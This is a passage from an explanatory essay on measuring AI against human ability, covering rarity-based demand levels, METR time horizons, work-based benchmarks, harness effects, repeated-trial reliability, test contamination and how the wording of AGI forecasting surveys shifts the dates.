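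The original ADeLe work used a rule of thumb that adds half a level, so an item that 1 percent of people can solve would be at 2.5. Each whole number then marks the middle of a band. For example, level 2 represents items that between 1 and 10 percent of people can solve, and the middle of that band on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2 percent. Readers who compare levels from different papers need to know which rule each paper uses.

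Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore started from published results on five sets of questions:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, which tests younger schoolchildren in mathematics and science
- ICAR, a free reasoning test that people take online
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study
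- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States answered.

They then asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. In one PISA question, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 percent succeeded. The prompt gives a language model the question, that success rate and a description of the students. The model then estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. An estimate of 5 percent would put the question at level 1.3.

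To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models results for one subgroup, such as men or a single country, and asked for the success rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the assumption that the whole sample would do as well as the subgroup.

The models did worse on the school tests, with average errors of 9 to 11 points on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. On TIMSS, reusing the subgroup's rate gave an error of about 13 points, lower than that of three of the five models. It also put the questions in a more accurate order of difficulty. The models' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the real results in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but the correlation was close to zero in a cluster that included Singapore, Finland,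 Egypt and Indonesia. This gap is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world, though Romero and colleagues present it as a useful measure of cultural distance.

The check is also easier than the real task. A model that can estimate the results of a group of schoolchildren from some of its members may not be able to estimate those of a 70-year-old farmer who left school at 10. When the models estimated success rates for the world, they disagreed widely. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates were on average 9 points away from the pupils' actual success rates, and the other four models' were 43 to 45 points away. For a question that 60 percent of pupils got right, one model could put the world success rate at 51 percent (level 0.3) and another at 16 percent (level 0.8). Without a sample of the world's population, nobody can tell which estimate is closer.

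Errors in the estimated rate matter most for the hardest questions. An error of 3 percentage points hardly changes the level when the true rate is 50 percent, but if the true rate is 1 percent and a model estimates 4 percent, the level drops from 2 to 1.4. So the method is least reliable for rare abilities, which testers need to measure to compare AI with leading specialists.

Romero and colleagues worked out how much rarer success became with each step up the ADeLe rubrics. Their main finding is that this factor, the base, differs between scales.

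| Scale | Base | Three steps up make success rarer by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 5 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 |

If these figures are right, a system that moves from level 1 to level 4 in comprehension passes far fewer people than one that makes the same move in knowledge. A system that scores 4 on both would have a balanced-looking ADeLe profile, although the knowledge score is much rarer among people. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other areas.

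The exact bases are doubtful because they rest on the language models' estimates, and some scales had few hard items. On the scale for understanding other minds, the harder levels even came out as easier for people, probably because there were too few examples. Whatever the exact bases are, two scales that both run from 0 to 5 can have steps of very different sizes.

The world's population is also an odd norm group for some purposes. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that, because it includes babies and people with dementia, "human-level" may be easier for an AI to reach than if the norm group were healthy, educated adults. They reply that the choice of group only fixes the unit. Once the scale exists, a tester can place nurses, 15-year-olds or AI systems on it and compare them directly.

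### How long the work takes a person

Working time is the simplest unit of the four. In the 2023 essay *Clarifying and Predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single idea of AGI with "t-AGI", where t is an amount of time. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams or diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would have to run large projects and learn new fields.

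Ngo's definition still contains the word "most" twice, and nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something narrower that it calls the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed. Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve:

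chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the ADeLe curve with the demand level replaced by the logarithm of t, the time a human needs for the task. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

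An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Employers usually want better than even odds, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon. Suppose b is 0.6 and the 50 percent horizon is 10 hours. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, the number of times the task length has to halve, so the 80 percent horizon is about two hours. At 99 percent the same curve gives only three minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because estimating it would take a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result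 completely.

The time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Forecasters often extend this trend. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

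Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. METR's previous set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, January 2026). METR later warned that results above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It solved so much of the set that too few hard tasks remained to show where it would start to fail. The human times for many of the longest tasks were also guesses, because measuring them would mean paying an expert for days.

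Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. If an agent fails a few very easy tasks for some odd reason, the curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. In March, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

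The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for this. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthens the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between professionals would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that doubles all the task times raises the whole trend line without making it steeper. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless the people timed on the hardest tasks were also the most skilled.

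Equal ratios of time aren't always equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

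Working time also mixes different kinds of difficulty. A long string of simple sums gives a system more chances to make a mistake, although the reasoning is no harder. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by rating length on a separate scale, called volume. METR partly avoids the problem by excluding jobs that someone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as one thousand-hour task.

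Most importantly, METR's horizons come largely from software tasks, and an agent that can do a day's programming may not be able to do an hour's nursing. In 2025, METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A single time horizon therefore can't represent a system any better than a single average can. A tester could instead time skilled people in each of the six occupations in the example battery and report a separate horizon for each.

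Some work is hard to put on the scale because nobody can check the result automatically. METR's November update included a few such tasks. Newsroom America describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, found a similar gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) when he compared estimates derived from METR's results with figures for AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

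### Above the best human

All four units are based on human performance, so they become less informative as AI surpasses the best people. Percentiles stop distinguishing between systems at all. If two systems beat all 1,000 adults in a sample, both get the top rank, even if one barely beat the best adult and the other solved problems that none of the adults could.

A scale based on rarity extends further, but it also has a limit. With about 8.3 billion people alive, an item that only one of them could solve would be at level 9.9. If nobody could solve it, p would be zero and the level would be undefined, because zero has no logarithm. In practice, the limit comes much sooner. Only one person in 100,000 can solve a level 5 item, so a tester would need a sample of several hundred thousand people to find even a few who could.

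One person's working time can't measure a task that takes longer than a career, which is 80,000 hours for someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Ngo therefore added the number of people, n, to his scale. A (t, n)-AGI outperforms n experts who work together for time t. He suggested that a superintelligence might be a system that could outperform eight billion people working for a year. This definition is clear, but nobody could run the test. Teams also vary in how well they divide up work, so 100 people working for a week are not equivalent to one person working for two years.

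Demand levels have no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues say testers could add items at level 7 or 8 without much change to the measured abilities of older systems, which would fail nearly all the new items. But someone would have to write the rubric for level 7, and no human success rates would show whether level 7 is as far above level 6 as level 6 is above level 5. Testers could still check the order of the levels by seeing whether systems that pass level 7 also pass level 6.

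For some tasks, testers can compare results directly. If the best human planner finds a delivery route of 100 kilometres and two AI systems find routes of 95 and 90, the systems have beaten the planner by 5 and 10 kilometres. But those distances apply only to that problem, so testers can't use them to tell whether a system is further ahead of people at planning routes than at law.

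## Does passing the tests mean being able to do the work?

A tester can use any of the four units to compare a system's test results with people's. Employers also need to know whether a system that passes the accountancy exam can do the accounts.

### What a pass shows about a person

A professional exam covers very little of the job. No question on a nursing exam tests whether a nurse can calm a frightened patient or notice that one has got out of bed. Employers rely on the exam anyway because people who pass it usually have other skills the job requires. Candidates for an American medical licence, for example, have to attend medical school, where they examine patients under supervision. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that passing an exam at the end of such training implies a level of expertise in people that it doesn't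 imply in AI.

How well a pass predicts readiness for the job depends on who takes the exam. Suppose 1,000 nursing graduates take one, and 900 of them are ready to work on a ward. If 90 percent of the ready graduates pass and 30 percent of the others do, 840 people pass, and 96 percent of them are ready. Now suppose 1,000 people who have memorised the textbooks but never seen a ward take the same exam. Only 100 are ready, and 90 percent of those pass as before, but 80 percent of the others also pass because they know the textbooks. In total 810 people pass, and only 11 percent of them are ready.

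Even among human job candidates, tests of knowledge predict performance only moderately well. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues found that job knowledge tests correlated at about 0.40 with performance at work, and tests in which candidates did a sample of the job correlated at about 0.33. For people, a knowledge test seems to be roughly as informative as a work sample, presumably because those who know the most about a job have usually done the most of it.

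### How the link can break

A language model has been trained on textbooks, guidelines and probably past exam papers, but it has never worked a shift as a nurse. It is like someone who has memorised the textbooks but never practised. Passing a nursing exam is therefore weak evidence that it can do the job, unless AI systems with exam knowledge also tend to have the other abilities nurses need.

Passing the tests is some evidence that an AI model can do the work. Models' scores have a strong general factor, so models that do better on exams tend to do better on other tests too. But a correlation only shows how models compare with one another. Models could improve at both exams and nursing, and rank in the same order on both, while even the best was still unfit to work on a ward.

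According to *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), many people inferred from models' high scores on the US medical licensing exam that the models had matched doctors' clinical reasoning. The scores were weak evidence for this because the exam is multiple choice. Other researchers then tested models on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the models' strong results there showed that the conclusion was partly correct.

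### Tests made from real work

Testers can avoid the inference by giving AI the work itself. Three benchmarks use projects that would take a professional hours or longer.

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (September 2025) | Experienced professionals in 44 occupations | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which | The best model at launch matched or beat the professional on 48% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so on 71% that December |
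| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients | Graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's | The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam (June 2026) | About 1,500 tasks from projects that experts had completed | Mostly automatic checks against the expert's result or a checklist | GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% |

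The best result was 48 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests came out a month apart, so progress in AI can't explain the gap. GDPval supplies the background files and usually requires something self-contained, such as a care plan or a legal brief. The Remote Labor Index includes architectural designs and animated videos, and a serious fault in one part can make the whole project unacceptable. In late 2025, someone could have cited a careful test to argue either that AI could do half of professional work or that it could do almost none.

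A single model's results also depend on how the test is designed. *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, January 2026) tested eight agents on long tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. The agents had to navigate several applications and a realistic set of files. The best agent succeeded on 24 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 scored lower than that, although it did well on GDPval.

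The early GDPval and Remote Labor Index results are too old to describe current systems. OpenAI, which created GDPval, reported no result on it for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Both tests need people to grade the work, which is expensive.

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the graders with programs. Its projects came from more than 250 experts in 55 fields of computer-based work. One of its examples of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Many tasks have a condition that the result must meet to score anything. For example, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the rest are.

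GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness was the best combination that Sun and colleagues tested. It had scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, an older test of command-line work. On Agents' Last Exam, it fully completed 38 percent of the easiest tasks, 23 percent of a set that covers all 55 fields, and none of the hardest.

The 59.3 percent score for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and probably includes partial credit. OpenAI doesn't say, but it lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7 percent. That is closer to the model's average of about 40 percent with partial credit in Sun and colleagues' own run than to the 22 percent of tasks it fully completed. In mid-November, LLM Reference's results page, *Agents' Last Exam*, showed a top score of 75.8, which was also an average with partial credit but on a version with 122 tasks.

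Partial credit can make a large difference to a model's score. Patel and colleagues gave three models 615 questions from business-school cases and marked the answers against checklists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88 percent with partial credit but met every criterion on only half the questions. Accounts that are 88 percent right might be useful to an accountant, but a client couldn't file them.

OpenAI's launch results for Astra include two academic exams but no licensing exams. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers specialist knowledge in many subjects.

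| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 48.7% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the drop from 96 to 59 percent doesn't measure how much worse Astra is at work than at exams. The order of the models is more informative. They rank in the same order on GPQA Diamond as on Agents' Last Exam, but in the reverse order on Humanity's Last Exam. Three models are too few to show that very hard exams are misleading in general, but an employer who chose among these three by their Humanity's Last Exam scores would have picked the one that did worst at the work.

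Sun and colleagues also looked at why one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness, failed. In about three-quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. Agents often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have opened specialist software. People pick up this kind of knowledge on the job, and exams rarely test it.

### One model, two scores

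GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, with two different memory setups. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises older material when the record gets long.

Both figures depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so 62.7 percent isn't the share of games that Astra solved. It also isn't necessarily below the human level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, though Astra's figures come from a different set that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

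According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
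|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

For Astra, keeping its reasoning between moves mattered much more than thinking for longer.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly overstate progress. After Astra's release, news reports set its 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only Sol's score came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 7.8 percent also understates Sol's ability, since its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material.

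TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. It did so in an adapted setup. In the standard harness, it scored 70.3 percent, nearly 8 points more than its predecessor. The adapted setups show almost no difference between the two models because both scored near the maximum.

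People played the games with their memories intact, so the adapted harness may give the fairer comparison. But a harness can also perform part of the task. The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with their harness, compared with about 30 percent before. A score like that is useful to someone buying a finished product, but working out what the model contributed also requires the standard score.

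Harnesses matter for office work too, though less. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed 24.0 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 13.2 percent. When Sun and colleagues put both models into a third company's harness, Cursor, they scored 20.7 and 20.4 percent. Most of the original gap between the two scores therefore came from the software around the models. Across the well-built systems, however, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

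### Right once or right every time

Many jobs consist of simple tasks that someone has to get right thousands of times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all four variants in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

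The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which required all 16 answers to be right, they averaged 86 percent. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent on a single try and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent, but on the stricter measure Claude Opus 5.5 was 29 points behind.

If a model had an independent 3 percent chance of getting each answer wrong, it would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better than that because they got most questions right every time and repeatedly failed a few. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries, and about half from questions it sometimes got right.

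The two kinds of error need different remedies. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to about 90 percent. If it is right only 20 percent of the time, the same procedure lowers it to about 10 percent. More thinking time helped a lot with text and symbols but much less with pictures, and visual errors accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

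### Familiar questions and outgrown tests

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. The usual sign is a high score on old questions and a much lower one on new ones. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it. OpenAI worried that models might have learned about the older flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws that had become known in the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on the second version.

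The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. A tester could separate the two explanations by using an older model whose training ended before either set of questions existed. Suppose the older model scores 60 percent on the old set and 55 percent on the new one, while a recent model scores 95 and 60. The new set then appears to be about 5 points harder, so contamination may account for the other 30 points of the recent model's drop.

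Designers mainly protect tests by keeping questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation announces record scores only on tasks that it hasn't published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Sun and colleagues released 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to replace the public ones over time. Patel and colleagues used business-school cases that publishers sell under licence, which are less likely to be in training data.

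When test questions are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Most of Humanity's Last Exam is public, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely checked 99 of its physics questions. The official answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score only about 84 percent, and a model that scored 95 percent would have to reproduce some of the errors.

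A test is saturated when the leading systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. GPQA Diamond is close to that point, since all six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6 and 96 percent. Scores can rise toward saturation quickly. Every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, scored 62.7 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

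Designers usually respond with harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam excludes every question that leading models could already answer when it was made (University of Sydney, 2026). When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent. These scores were low largely because of how the questions were selected, so they were a poor guide to how far AI still had to go. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65 percent with tools.

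Stricter scoring can also make an easy test useful again. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models were only about 2 points apart when scored on a single try, but 12 points apart when they had to be right on every try.

### What one odd failure shows

A single failure is weak evidence about ability. A model that answered 100 million easy questions a day with 99.99 percent accuracy would still make 10,000 mistakes, and people would share the most absurd ones. But under Toby Walsh's standard for AGI, one trivial failure outweighs any number of successes.

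Kelly and colleagues found that a model that failed one question usually answered close variants of it correctly. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, although the models almost always answered the other three correctly. Something about that variant must have caused the failures, since the models could evidently solve puzzles of that type.

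People make mistakes in patterns too. Kelly and colleagues gave an initial set of 315 questions to human volunteers, who got 80 percent right. The volunteers did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic, rule-following and logic, while the order was reversed for the models. Asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. This mistake doesn't mean that people can't reason about history.

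For the final test, the researchers kept only questions that at least three out of four people had answered correctly and at least one model had got wrong. This favoured people, yet they scored 91 percent on a single try, below the best models. The volunteers answered each question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86 percent. If people had an independent 9 percent chance of error on each try, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

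An odd failure does matter when it affects something the job requires. A hospital that uses AI to read drug labels needs to know how often the AI misreads one, even if it reads nearly all of them correctly. Managers have also built checks around tasks where people tend to make mistakes, such as long sums. They may have no check on tasks that people rarely get wrong, such as counting the boxes in a photograph.

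### Filling in the battery

The battery of six occupations and five skill levels relied on exams with short written answers. These exams are worth keeping because they are cheap, cover many topics and already have human results for comparison. A system that fails the accountancy exam is unlikely to be a good accountant. The designer should add work samples, easy items and repeated trials to find out whether a system that passes can do the job.

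A work sample for accountants might consist of scanned receipts, bank statements and a request for quarterly accounts. Practising accountants should do the same task as the AI system, and graders should mark all the work blind. The test results should include both the average score with partial credit and the share of tasks that the system fully completed.

Running an agent on one task in Agents' Last Exam cost $3 to $10 on average. At that rate, ten work samples at every level of every occupation would cost $900 to $3,000 per system, plus the graders' time. A score based on ten tasks is uncertain by about 30 points either way, compared with about 14 points for 50 tasks, so the designer should combine the levels and report one result per occupation.

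Easy items should cover things that everyone in the occupation does without much thought, such as reading the date on an invoice or copying a total into the right column. The designer should draw them from a list of daily tasks. Kelly and colleagues chose theirs from known AI failures, which is a good way to find weaknesses but makes errors look more common than they would be at work.

The system should answer each easy item several times. If it gives n independent answers without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 1 percent after 300 answers and 0.1 percent after 3,000. Those answers should cover many different items, because repeating the same few questions can't reveal a mistake that the system always makes on a different one.

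The designer should run the whole battery twice, in a standard harness and in the one customers would use. Suppose that in the customers' harness, a system scores 92 percent on the accountancy exams, fully completes 55 percent of the work samples, and gets 97 percent of the easy items right on every try. An accounting firm could use it to draft accounts for a person to check, but shouldn't let it file them.

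## How can forecasters track progress without one arrival date?

A test battery with five skill levels helps forecasters only if AI takes some time to move from one level to the next. If AI went from worse than a beginner to better than a leading specialist in a month, nobody could record the stages in between, and people would need little more than a single arrival date.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

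Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people greatly exaggerate the difference in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein. He puts the two almost side by side on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond ours. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). If they are right, AI could take decades to match the least able people and then overtake the most able within months.

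Results from games suggest a wider range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compiles how long machines took to improve from one human standard to another.

| Game | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300, a modest amateur, to 2800, a world champion | About 40 years |
| Draughts | From a respectable amateur to a win over the second-highest-rated player ever | About 40 years |
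| Go | Most of the way from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Jeopardy! (a quiz show) | From a weaker champion to better than the best champion | 2 or 3 years |

The Jeopardy! figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that the whole range would have taken at least ten years.

Three of the four cases are board games, in which champions have practised for years and most people have not. General intelligence may depend less on training, so its range could be narrower. But the similarity of human brains doesn't prove that it is. Runners have nearly identical bodies too, but the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs.

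AI crossed the upper half of the human range much faster in forecasting world events, taking about two years. The median member of the public once ranked second on the ForecastBench test, behind only "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that about a year later, in October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd, mostly because language models had overtaken it. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably drawn level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

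A separate contest on Metaculus gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a statistical tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The time AI takes to cross a range of human skill is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. AI was improving much faster in 2025 than in 1975, so crossing times of two years for forecasting and forty for chess don't show that forecasters differ less in skill than chess players do.

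If AI crosses the human range quickly, a spectrum of ability can look like a threshold. Suppose a new leading model comes out every four months. If AI takes 40 years to cross the human range, testers will see about 120 models inside it. If it takes two years, they will see about six. If it takes three months, they will see at most one, and a graph of the results will show failures followed by superhuman scores, with at most one result in between. The release schedule would cause that gap, even though systems with intermediate abilities are possible.

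If AI moves through the stages quickly, the effect on people who have to respond can be the same as that of a real threshold. A nursing school that needs three years to change its courses can't make use of stages that last three months each.

### How wording moves the date

A forecast can depend heavily on which question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked one group of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every *task*, and a smaller group when they would do so in every *occupation*. The first group's answer was 2047 and the second's was 2116, a gap of 69 years. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

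An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also put the date for occupations more than sixty years after the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before giving dates, the group asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected machines to take over last. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work or allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

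Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. The other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. The published date weights the two equally because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

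Meanwhile, a forecast date may stay much the same when a change in the question ought to move it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their answer was 2060. Researchers in 2016 had given 2058 for a harder standard, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, but respondents may also have reacted to the general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the percentages.

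A newer survey uses a more exact definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that met four conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- It does so in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- It does so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

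The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80 percent chance. For an expert with exactly these views, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50 percent when the conditional chance reached 62.5 percent, since 62.5 percent of 80 is 50. Experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so it would reach 62.5 percent around 2057. Reading the 2050 date as "more likely than not by 2050" therefore puts even odds about seven years too early.

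The definition is also all-or-nothing. AI that met the standard in every occupation except one would not count, and the forecast does not show how close AI might come to meeting the definition or how soon.

### Lists of tests, and how they age

Metaculus avoids asking people to judge whether AI is human-level. Its main AGI question, the source of the date of about 2033, asks when one system will be able to do all of the following:

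- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, with suitable robot hands
- average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with no subject below 75
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.

Passing all four tests takes at least as long as passing the slowest one. Suppose a forecaster gives the chances of a pass by 2030 as 95 percent for the Turing test, 40 percent for the car, 98 percent for the exam and 95 percent for the programming. The chance of passing all four is about 35 percent if the results are unrelated, and it can't exceed 40 percent even if they are related. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about the car. A newspaper could therefore report the date as a forecast of general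 intelligence even though it has come to depend mainly on robot dexterity.

A fixed list of tests also has the faults of the tests on it. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions and found errors in 57 percent of those on virology, so a system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75 percent in that subject. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, refers to a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019.

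Tests based on real work become outdated for a different reason: AI changes the work that remains. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers measuring the share of requested improvements to open-source software that AI can make on its own. As AI improves, it will complete the requests it can handle and leave only those it can't, so the share could stay close to zero however capable AI becomes. Job descriptions can shift in the same way, as employers give people the work that machines can't do.

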